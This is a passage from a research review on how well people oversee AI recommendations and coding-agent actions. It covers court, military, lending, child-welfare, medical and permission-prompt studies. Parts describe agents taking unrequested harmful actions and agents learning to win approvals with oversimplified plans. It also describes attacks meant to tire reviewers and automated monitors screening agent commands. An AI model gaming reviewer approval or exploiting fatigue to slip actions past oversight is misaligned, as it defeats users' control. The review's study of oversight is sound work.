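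The researchers trained law students to apply a detailed checklist, and the students took 14.1 minutes per case. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. At four minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of work. At 14.1 minutes it would be 7,050 hours, a difference of about three full-time employees.

Haste could plausibly explain the defects that the researchers' audit found in granted judgments, but nobody has proven it by having the same attorneys review the same files more slowly. Students in the experiment with the AI assistant had up to ten minutes per case, so their results can't show how many of the assistant's errors an attorney would catch in four minutes. Even if the assistant cut the checklist users' review time by a quarter, as it did for the students, a full review would still take more than ten minutes.

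Unlike a countdown, a queue lets reviewers move time from one case to another. An attorney could spend 14 minutes on one file in ten, leaving just under three minutes for each of the other nine. But it is hard to know which file needs the 14 minutes before reading it. The assistant's warnings could help with the choice, but files with defects the assistant overlooked would then get even less attention, so reviewers would make more errors of omission.

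A proper test of queues would give two groups the same cases but different amounts of time in total, and let them divide that time as they liked. The alien experiment came close, because its 60-second limit was only a recommendation, but its participants could not know in advance which puzzles the AI would get wrong.

### More options than anyone can read

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) to test AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. In the second exercise, held in Las Vegas that summer, six company teams and one military team built software to choose the best available weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two companies'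 tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

A person who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 options would need almost 17 hours. In the hour that the software took, that person could look at 360 options, or 18 of the roughly 300 that the software offered for each problem.

A reviewer doesn't have to read all 300 options to find one that works, but at this speed software will have to choose which 18 they see. The reviewer can reject a bad option near the top of the list but can't notice a much better one at number 200. Checking the ranking therefore matters more than checking the options, and someone would have to do that beforehand by testing the software on problems with known answers.

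The Department of War says the tools are about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. If a tool produced 6,000 options, 1,800 would be invalid at 70 percent validity and 600 at 90 percent.

Having so many options helps the reviewer in one way, because rejecting a valid option wastes little more than the time it takes to look at the next one. Suppose 90 percent of options are valid and wrongly rejecting one does a hundredth of the harm of accepting an invalid one. The best threshold is then to reject an option when the likelihood ratio of invalid to valid is above 0.09, instead of 9 if both mistakes were equally harmful. The reviewer should therefore accept an option only when the evidence strongly favours it, which works only if ten seconds is enough to find any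 evidence.

The task in the third exercise, in September 2025, was to produce complete courses of action, such as how a bomber should approach a target and which aircraft should refuel or protect it. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" and that the tools could produce plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met the standard.

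The gap between 97 and 48 percent probably exaggerates the machines' advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and chose problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. They also replaced the classified data that participants knew with unclassified approximations. Participants had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and forgot some of what they had read, while the company with the best tool had reformatted all the data for its software. The 97 percent is also the best tool's result, while the 48 percent covers people in general.

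Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. Henley adds that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays manually.

The larger gap for human oversight is that the published results compare machine plans with human plans but give no hit rate or false alarm rate for people checking them. They therefore don't show whether an operator would have caught the 3 percent of the best tool's plans that were invalid. That question becomes urgent when armies use AI to choose targets. People who struggle to write a valid plan in 19 minutes might still be good at spotting a flaw in someone else's, since it may be easier to see that an aircraft lacks the fuel for a route than to work out the route. The exercise did find that operators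 came to trust the tools more, but trust would rise whether or not they were checking the plans carefully.

Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that a 2026 Air Force battle management exercise again led to faster decisions.

### Can a fast AI free time for hard decisions?

Speed could also improve oversight. If an AI handles routine cases quickly and accurately, people can spend longer on the few that need them. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in the third DASH exercise, told Henley that AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". The experiment with law students supports part of this argument, since those who had the court assistant were both faster and more accurate than those working alone. But it didn't test whether people would spend the time they saved on harder cases.

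Whether staff spend their time on the right files depends on where the AI's mistakes are. Suppose court staff have 400 minutes for 100 files, or four minutes each. With an AI's help, they clear 80 files in two minutes each, which leaves 12 minutes for each of the other 20. If most of the AI's errors are in those 20 files, staff have three times as long to find them. But if the errors are spread evenly, four-fifths of them are in files that now get half as much time as before. The argument therefore holds only if the AI is good at recognising its own doubtful cases, as well as usually right.

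People also have to use the extra time to think for themselves. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council and decide whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution dispute. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only towards the end and some not at all.

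With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better-supported essays, averaging 3.8 points if they had it only at the start and 3.5 if they had it throughout, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who had begun alone tended to do better. The extra 20 minutes improved their essays a lot but did little for those who had started with the chatbot. Those who started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than people who had no chatbot. The researchers planted no false answers, so the experiment tested reasoning rather than error detection, but a reviewer who has not absorbed the file is poorly placed to notice that a recommendation contradicts it.

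To test the case for speed convincingly, researchers would randomly assign whole teams to work with or without an AI, with the same caseload and hours. They would plant errors in both the cases the AI marked as doubtful and those it marked as routine, and record how long people spent on each. The AI would have freed time usefully if the assisted teams spent more time on difficult cases and caught more errors there, without missing so many in the routine cases that the gain disappeared. The caseload would have to stay fixed, because a manager who sees files clearing faster may assign more.

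## What happens when some of the data is missing?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can check a recommendation only against the facts they have. A loan officer may know why an applicant was out of work when the AI has only the dates. The AI may have used bank records that the officer can't open. Or neither may have any sign that the applicant's biggest customer is about to go bankrupt. An officer who knows something the AI lacks should correct its estimate, and one who can't see its data should ask for it. If neither has the deciding fact, the officer should find it, pass the case to someone else or delay the decision.

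### When the reviewer knows more than the AI

A person can improve the decisions of an AI that is more accurate than they are. Suppose an AI judges 85 of 100 loan applications correctly, and an officer working alone would judge 70 correctly. In five of the AI's 15 mistakes, the applicant looks risky because of an employment gap that the officer knows was harmless. The officer's accuracy affects the result only in the cases they change, so if they change only those five decisions, 90 are correct.

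The size of the correction matters too. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant with a two-year gap has a 40 percent chance of defaulting, and the lender refuses anyone above 20 percent. The estimate is based on past applicants with the same gap. Three-quarters had lost their jobs, and half of those defaulted. The other quarter had been in training, and a tenth of those defaulted (0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40). The officer knows that this applicant was in training, so the right estimate is 10 percent, which is below the lender's limit, and the lender should approve the loan.

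An officer who splits the difference between 10 and 40 gets 25 percent and refuses. For a second applicant, the officer and the AI again estimate 10 and 40 percent, but the officer is relying only on a good impression, not special knowledge. The AI's estimate is better this time, but splitting the difference still gives 25. The ideal weight of advice is 0 for the first applicant and 1 for the second, while this officer used 0.5 for both. A reviewer who used the ideal weights would also average 0.5, so an exercise that reports only the average weight gives the same result for a good reviewer and one who always splits the difference.

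In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked online participants to forecast demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's, giving it the same weight whether or not they had valuable information that it lacked. They therefore followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

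Telling participants which data the algorithm used cut their error by 25 percent, even though they still could not see how it worked. Another procedure cut error by 34 percent. It steered participants away from averaging their own forecast with the algorithm's, and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for information that they alone had. For example, a shop manager who knows that a promotion will sell 30 extra units would raise the algorithm's forecast from 100 to 130, whatever their own forecast had been. But the manager first has to know whether the algorithm already included the promotion. If it did, adding 30 units would count the promotion twice.

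Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, measured how much it helps when people have information that the AI lacks. Their participants estimated the prices of 15 American houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI had each house's address, size and number of rooms. About half of the 101 participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the researchers withheld from the AI.

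| Average error | Without a photograph | With a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with the photograph were still much less accurate than the AI, but they reduced its error by about 9 percent. Without the photograph, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants with photographs reduced the AI's average error by $15,071. Always choosing the closer of the two estimates, their own or the AI's, would have reduced it by $61,970. Moving towards their own estimate when it was the better one reduced the error by $27,860, but their other changes, which mostly made the AI's estimate worse, increased it by a net $12,789. Their advantage would also shrink if the lender or estate agent bought a model that could read photographs.

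Private information had a more modest effect at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the profits from loans approved in 2024 with the profits the AI's recommended terms would have brought. The AI used more than 20,000 variables, but the loan officers also held a 30-minute online meeting with the applicant. They approved many loans that the AI would have refused. On average, their changes to the AI's terms reduced profit by about 0.5 percent of the money lent, though they helped in 52 percent of cases.

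The officers added more value when their notes contained facts that are hard to put in a database, such as the reason for a lawsuit or a family's willingness to help with repayments. The link was weak, and an officer who writes down such facts may also be more careful in other ways. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any losses the officers prevented by rejecting applications.

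### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare chance to see how staff respond to wrong scores in real work. Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that someone will report the child again or that the authorities will remove the child from home. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", but a screener can still skip it with a supervisor's approval.

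The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool miscalculated some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. Most were equal or close, but some were far off. The screeners also had the call itself and the county's records on the family, including past welfare cases and criminal history. Those records were correct even when the tool had read them as zeros.

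The screeners were good at spotting high-risk cases that the tool had scored too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families and for 15 percent of the others. When the corrected score was high enough to require an investigation, screeners were about equally likely to order one regardless of the score they saw, so the low scores caused few errors of omission.

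Screeners were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode 34 percent of all "mandatory" labels and 43 percent of those that the corrected score did not support. The hit rate was therefore 43 percent and the false alarm rate somewhat below 34 percent, a modest difference. But overriding a correct label was not necessarily a mistake, because the score measures one kind of risk, and screeners also have to consider what the caller alleged and how many investigations the county can carry out.

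The corrected scores are also an imperfect standard for judging screeners' decisions. Some records had changed after the call for ordinary reasons, such as a revised finding about which adult had harmed the child. If an investigation led to the change, the corrected score would partly reflect the screener's decision to investigate, which would make the screener look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

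Because the screeners were doing their real jobs and the researchers planted no errors, this is stronger evidence about ordinary work than a laboratory result, though weaker evidence about why the screeners did well. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the screeners' access to the original records and their experience deciding without a score. People who join the hotline now have never worked without a score and may not read the records as closely.

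### When the reviewer cannot see what the AI used

The screeners could look up the family's records, but they did not know which records the tool had used. In interviews described in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), they said they wanted help with this. Without that help, a reviewer can't tell whether a worrying fact should raise the score or already has. The paper also reports that prompting people to think about facts the AI could not observe changed how they combined their information, though not necessarily for the better.

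Giving reviewers the AI's data can help. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* reports an experiment in which participants made a high-stakes decision with a recommender system. The researchers varied the system's reliability and how much of its information participants could see. Participants who saw more of the information performed better, relied less on bad advice, and could identify the situations in which the system tended to fail.

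In many workplaces, though, the reviewer has to ask for the information. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people do. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed people should get a real $10,000 loan. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports that there were 2,512 participants.

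In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation of them. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than others to see the ratings and more likely to skip the explanations, especially if they had heard that the explanations might involve race and gender. This difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. These participants were apparently avoiding finding out that the profitable choice was also discriminatory. People who learned that the AI had penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override it.

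Chan ran a second experiment without the moral conflict, using materials similar to the loan example above. Participants predicted whether an applicant with a two-year employment gap had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk. They could bid money for one line naming the main reason for the label. They then learned from a free note that the applicant had spent the gap in an accredited training programme, and bid again.

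The note should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose the reason for the 40 percent estimate is equally likely to be the gap or the applicant's debts. Before the note arrives, the risk is 40 percent either way, so learning the reason changes nothing. After it arrives, the risk is 10 percent if the reason was the gap and still 40 percent if it was the debts. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason estimates the risk at 25 percent and refuses the loan, while one who knows it can approve the loan if the reason was the gap and refuse it if it was the debts.

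Participants instead bid 25.6 percent less after reading the note. They may have felt they now had the answer and needed nothing more. But everyone bid in the same order, following the registered plan in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), so some of the drop could have come from being asked twice. Better evidence comes from comparing them with participants who first worked through the two possibilities with a short guide. Those participants' bids rose by 23.7 percent. People can evidently follow the reasoning, but few work it out unprompted.

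Outside the laboratory, chatbot users also leave most answers unquestioned. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of them. Almost a third of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address. A user who wanted to check the rest would usually have had to look elsewhere or ask the chatbot for a source.

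The 28.7 percent figure probably understates how much people check, because the records don't capture users opening links or searching the web. It also doesn't measure whether the checks worked. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the system that gave the first one. A language model labeled the replies. A human auditor agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody estimated how many such replies the model missed.

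### When nobody has the deciding fact

If neither the reviewer nor the AI has the deciding fact, rejecting the recommendation doesn't help much. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no recommendations for 100 patients, and 20 of them lack an important blood test. The AI is right about 12 of those 20 and 76 of the other 80, for a total of 88. A warning appears on the 20 incomplete cases. If the reviewer reverses all 20 of those recommendations, only eight are right and the total falls to 84. If the reviewer orders the missing tests and this raises accuracy to the 95 percent seen in the other 80 cases, 19 of the 20 are right and the total rises to 95.

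A warning is therefore useful only if reviewers are willing to say that they don't know yet. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let participants decline to answer. The researchers chose an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In two of the experiments, some participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined:

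| Condition | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Advice displayed automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Advice displayed automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When a correct answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, a participant should answer only if they are more than 50 percent sure. Participants who could request advice and had money at stake answered 92 percent of the questions, but only about 16 percent of their responses were correct. In an earlier experiment, access to the AI raised participants' confidence from about 30 to 76 points when no money was at stake.

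Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI could not have been sensible here, since it was nearly always wrong. But participants could not have known that in advance, and stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so it was not unreasonable to believe a chatbot about a film. The experiments show more clearly that an answer on the screen removes the feeling of not knowing, which usually prompts people to stop. Money at stake made people ask for less advice and decline a little more often, but it did not restore that feeling.

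When an AI admits uncertainty, people often trust all its answers less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. In another experiment, numerical confidence scores did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. This is to be expected when the person and the AI lack the same fact. Neither result counts against sending such cases to someone better informed.

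Evidence from real conversations only weakly supports using uncertain wording. Biswas and Lin found that when a chatbot hedged, users asked for evidence slightly more often relative to disagreeing outright, but they may also have been asking harder questions at those times. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported that a list of specific sources of uncertainty helped them judge when to trust the system less. Such a list is more useful than a general hedge because reviewers can see from it what they need to find out, but the evidence that it helped is self-reported.

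In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. This saves time if the confidence is justified. But a model with a missing input can be confidently wrong, and reviewers then give less attention to a case that needs it.

A fixed rule may use an AI's scores for its possible answers better than people do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on visual reasoning puzzles, then calculated how accurate a simple rule would have been. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its first choice is well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeps the person's. It would have been more accurate than any of the groups of participants. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs to be tested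 with new people.

Confidence scores may not reveal that data is missing. Many medical models fill in a missing test result with an estimate, a step called imputation, and the recommendation then looks the same as one based on complete data. Clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics who tried the system in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) could see which data it had used, and one of them questioned how it had filled the gaps. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024), a study of clinicians' views, recommends displaying uncertainty clearly and training staff in how missing values affect predictions. Both papers support making the gaps visible, but a doctor who doubts an estimated value may still not order the test.

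Even a good display can mark only the gaps its designers anticipated. A resident in the copilot study complained of the system's "observational blind spots", such as slight swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state. Software can flag a missing blood test result, but it may have no field for recording that a patient seems a little more confused than yesterday.

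## What happens when a reviewer must approve many actions in a row?

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention to each request as they approve more of them. Even a reviewer with enough time and data may stop checking after approving dozens of similar requests. This is a daily problem with coding agents, many of which ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes sessions with hundreds of such prompts.

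### Why attention falls

Dangerous requests are rare, so nearly every careful check ends in approval. Suppose a developer spends 15 seconds on each of 200 requests a day, and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. The developer spends 50 minutes a day checking and finds something to refuse about once every ten days. A colleague who approves everything unread saves all that time and usually sees no harm. When something goes wrong, the damage may not show until much later, so the colleague learns little even from the mistake.

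In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals from tired reviewers as evidence of trust and ask even less often. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar risk in training. If developers reward an agent for getting approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans.

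A better AI also gives people less reason to check its recommendations. Dell'Acqua models this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A reviewer gains 1 for a correct decision and can give up C to make a check that always finds the right answer. Checking is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C.

Suppose C is 0.2 and the AI reports the same confidence in every answer. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, the reviewer checks every answer and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85 percent of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and is wrong in 15 percent of cases. The more accurate AI leads to worse decisions, even though the reviewer has acted sensibly given the effort a check takes. A patient or customer harmed by the mistakes might prefer that the reviewer make the extra effort.

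The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking always works. If people who checked were right only 80 percent of the time, they would do better to accept the AI's answers without checking, because the AI is right 85 percent of the time.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model with 181 professional recruiters and a prediction program much simpler than today's agents. The recruiters decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. Each reviewed 44 résumés, for a total of 7,964 reviews. The résumés described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew their scores. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

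Chance determined whether a recruiter worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or all of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters judged four résumés alone and eight with their assigned AI, learning after each whether they were right. The main results come from the last 32 résumés, without feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. These are approximate averages, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

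| Group | Seconds per résumé | AI recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | does not apply | 72% |
| AI right 75% of the time | 30 | 53% | 75% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| AI always right | 19 | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85 percent AI, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. Recruiters with the better AI were about as quick as those with no AI. The weaker AI made people slow down, but these times don't show that the better AI made them less attentive.

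The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p about 0.5). On a ten-point measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the gap was larger but only borderline significant (p about 0.05). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this larger gap would appear in a new experiment. Collins also points out that the instructions not only gave different percentages but also described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", so the wording may have affected how people worked.

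Based on the last two columns of the table, recruiters appear to have rejected about half of the better AI's wrong recommendations and nearly all of the weaker AI's. The second figure is implausibly high, since recruiters working alone were right only 72 percent of the time, and small errors in the averages would change it a lot. Recruiters also rejected about 22 percent of the better AI's correct recommendations, which lowered their accuracy more than missing its errors did. As Collins notes, they would have done better to follow the better AI every time.

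The experiment therefore supports the idea that people look longer when they expect more errors, but it's a poor argument for giving them a worse AI. It also shows little about fatigue. Accuracy barely changed between the first and second halves of the main task, although recruiters worked faster in the second.

### One dangerous request among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval fatigue. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

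Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. An automated check, in which a model screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full comparison follows:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5 percent. Having them review the commands that passed the check would have added very little protection, unless they had behaved differently in that role.

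Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. If it was not, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

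Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only part of the failure. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command early on, before they had much time to tire. Some may have brought the habit from their own work, and others may never have meant to read the prompts.

The testers also had little to lose, since the code was not theirs, no real project was at risk, and clicking "approve" in a study seems safe. Developers working on their own projects might check more carefully, and would know better which commands made sense. Anthropic was also announcing a product that replaces these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts fail. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers or the automated check in the experiment, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

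Some evidence from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or their caution.

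### Why people reject plans more often

Users of Claude Code reject 3 percent of permission requests and 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most permission requests are harmless and a careful reviewer should approve them, so the low rejection rate does not by itself show carelessness. The higher rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no to the agent.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the intended outcome. It also comes at a natural pause, before the developer has invested time in the result. But people can reject a safe plan because they want a different design. The 39 percent therefore shows that users engage with the work, but we can't tell from it how many dangerous plans they would catch.

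Developers may also focus on what they think matters most. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the code afterwards does not replace reviewing the actions, because an action can expose private data or delete a file without leaving a trace in the code.

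In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, reported approving actions without close review more often than others did. They may have used agents more heavily, which would have given them both more prompts to approve and more chances to hear about problems. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test what developers would miss.

Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the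 prompt did not make clear what the action would do, so even reading it might not have helped (some reports fall into both groups). The analysis covers only cases in which something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often approval fails.

### A game in which players expect threats

People catch far more dangerous requests when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a 2026 browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's requests under time pressure. Players made more than 409,000 decisions in over 40,000 plays. The average player missed about one threat in three, whereas 86 percent of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command.

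This vigilance also led to false alarms. Players blocked three of the harmless requests between 43 and 59 percent of the time. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Seven percent approved everything.

About 34 percent of the requests were threats, a far higher share than developers see at work, so players had good reason to reject more. They had also chosen to play a game about spotting threats, and many probably came from a technology forum where people had discussed it. The results therefore can't predict how many threats developers catch in practice. They suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous request when they are looking for one, so Anthropic's testers may have failed mainly because they weren't looking. However, the two groups saw different requests, and no experiment has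 compared people with and without a warning on the same requests.

Players improved over the first few decisions, then missed more threats towards the end of a session. This resembles fatigue, but the average play had only about ten decisions, whereas the refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment was lowest at 50 or more prompts. The game's creator suggests that players rushed as the clock ran out.

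### Does long use of AI erode skill?

Attention can recover after a break, but a reviewer who has lost the skill to judge the work will miss errors even when alert. The strongest measured case of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

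The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. However, the drop in the average number of adenomas per examination could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. If doctors looked more briefly on days without the software, they were making less effort and may not have lost any skill.

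A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
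| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software. Their results afterwards were still better than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range is from a 24 percent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 percent rise. This is consistent with some loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The trials used different software and counted different growths, and six doctors are too few to draw conclusions about doctors in general.

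Randomised experiments with laypeople show a quicker effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who lost access to an AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. That is too little time to forget arithmetic, so these people probably became less willing to work through a problem alone. Something similar could explain the Polish result, since those doctors worked some days with AI and some without. There is therefore much stronger evidence that people stop looking for problems than that experts lose the ability to spot them.

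### Larger decisions or automated screening

One conclusion from this evidence is that reviewers should make fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge them as a whole. This suits work that the reviewer can undo, such as edits to a draft. The review comes too late if one of the actions has already sent a confidential file to a stranger. The agent can show the reviewer a plan beforehand, but it may later depart from that plan.

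Cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

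| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set their own rules saw far fewer prompts but blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, which postponed most decisions, and then usually approved the action when asked. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan did not test this explanation. Yan also added some participants to this group later, without random assignment. Some of the approvals were reasonable, since few people would object to an agent calling the airport to confirm a flight.

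The experiment only partly tests the case for larger decisions, because people still judged one action at a time. A better test would plant the same dangerous step in a plan, in a batch of finished work and in a series of separate prompts.

The other conclusion is that software should screen routine actions and people should handle the most important ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to reach human reviewers. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. Automated screening would help against these attacks because the software did not tire, at least in Anthropic's experiment.

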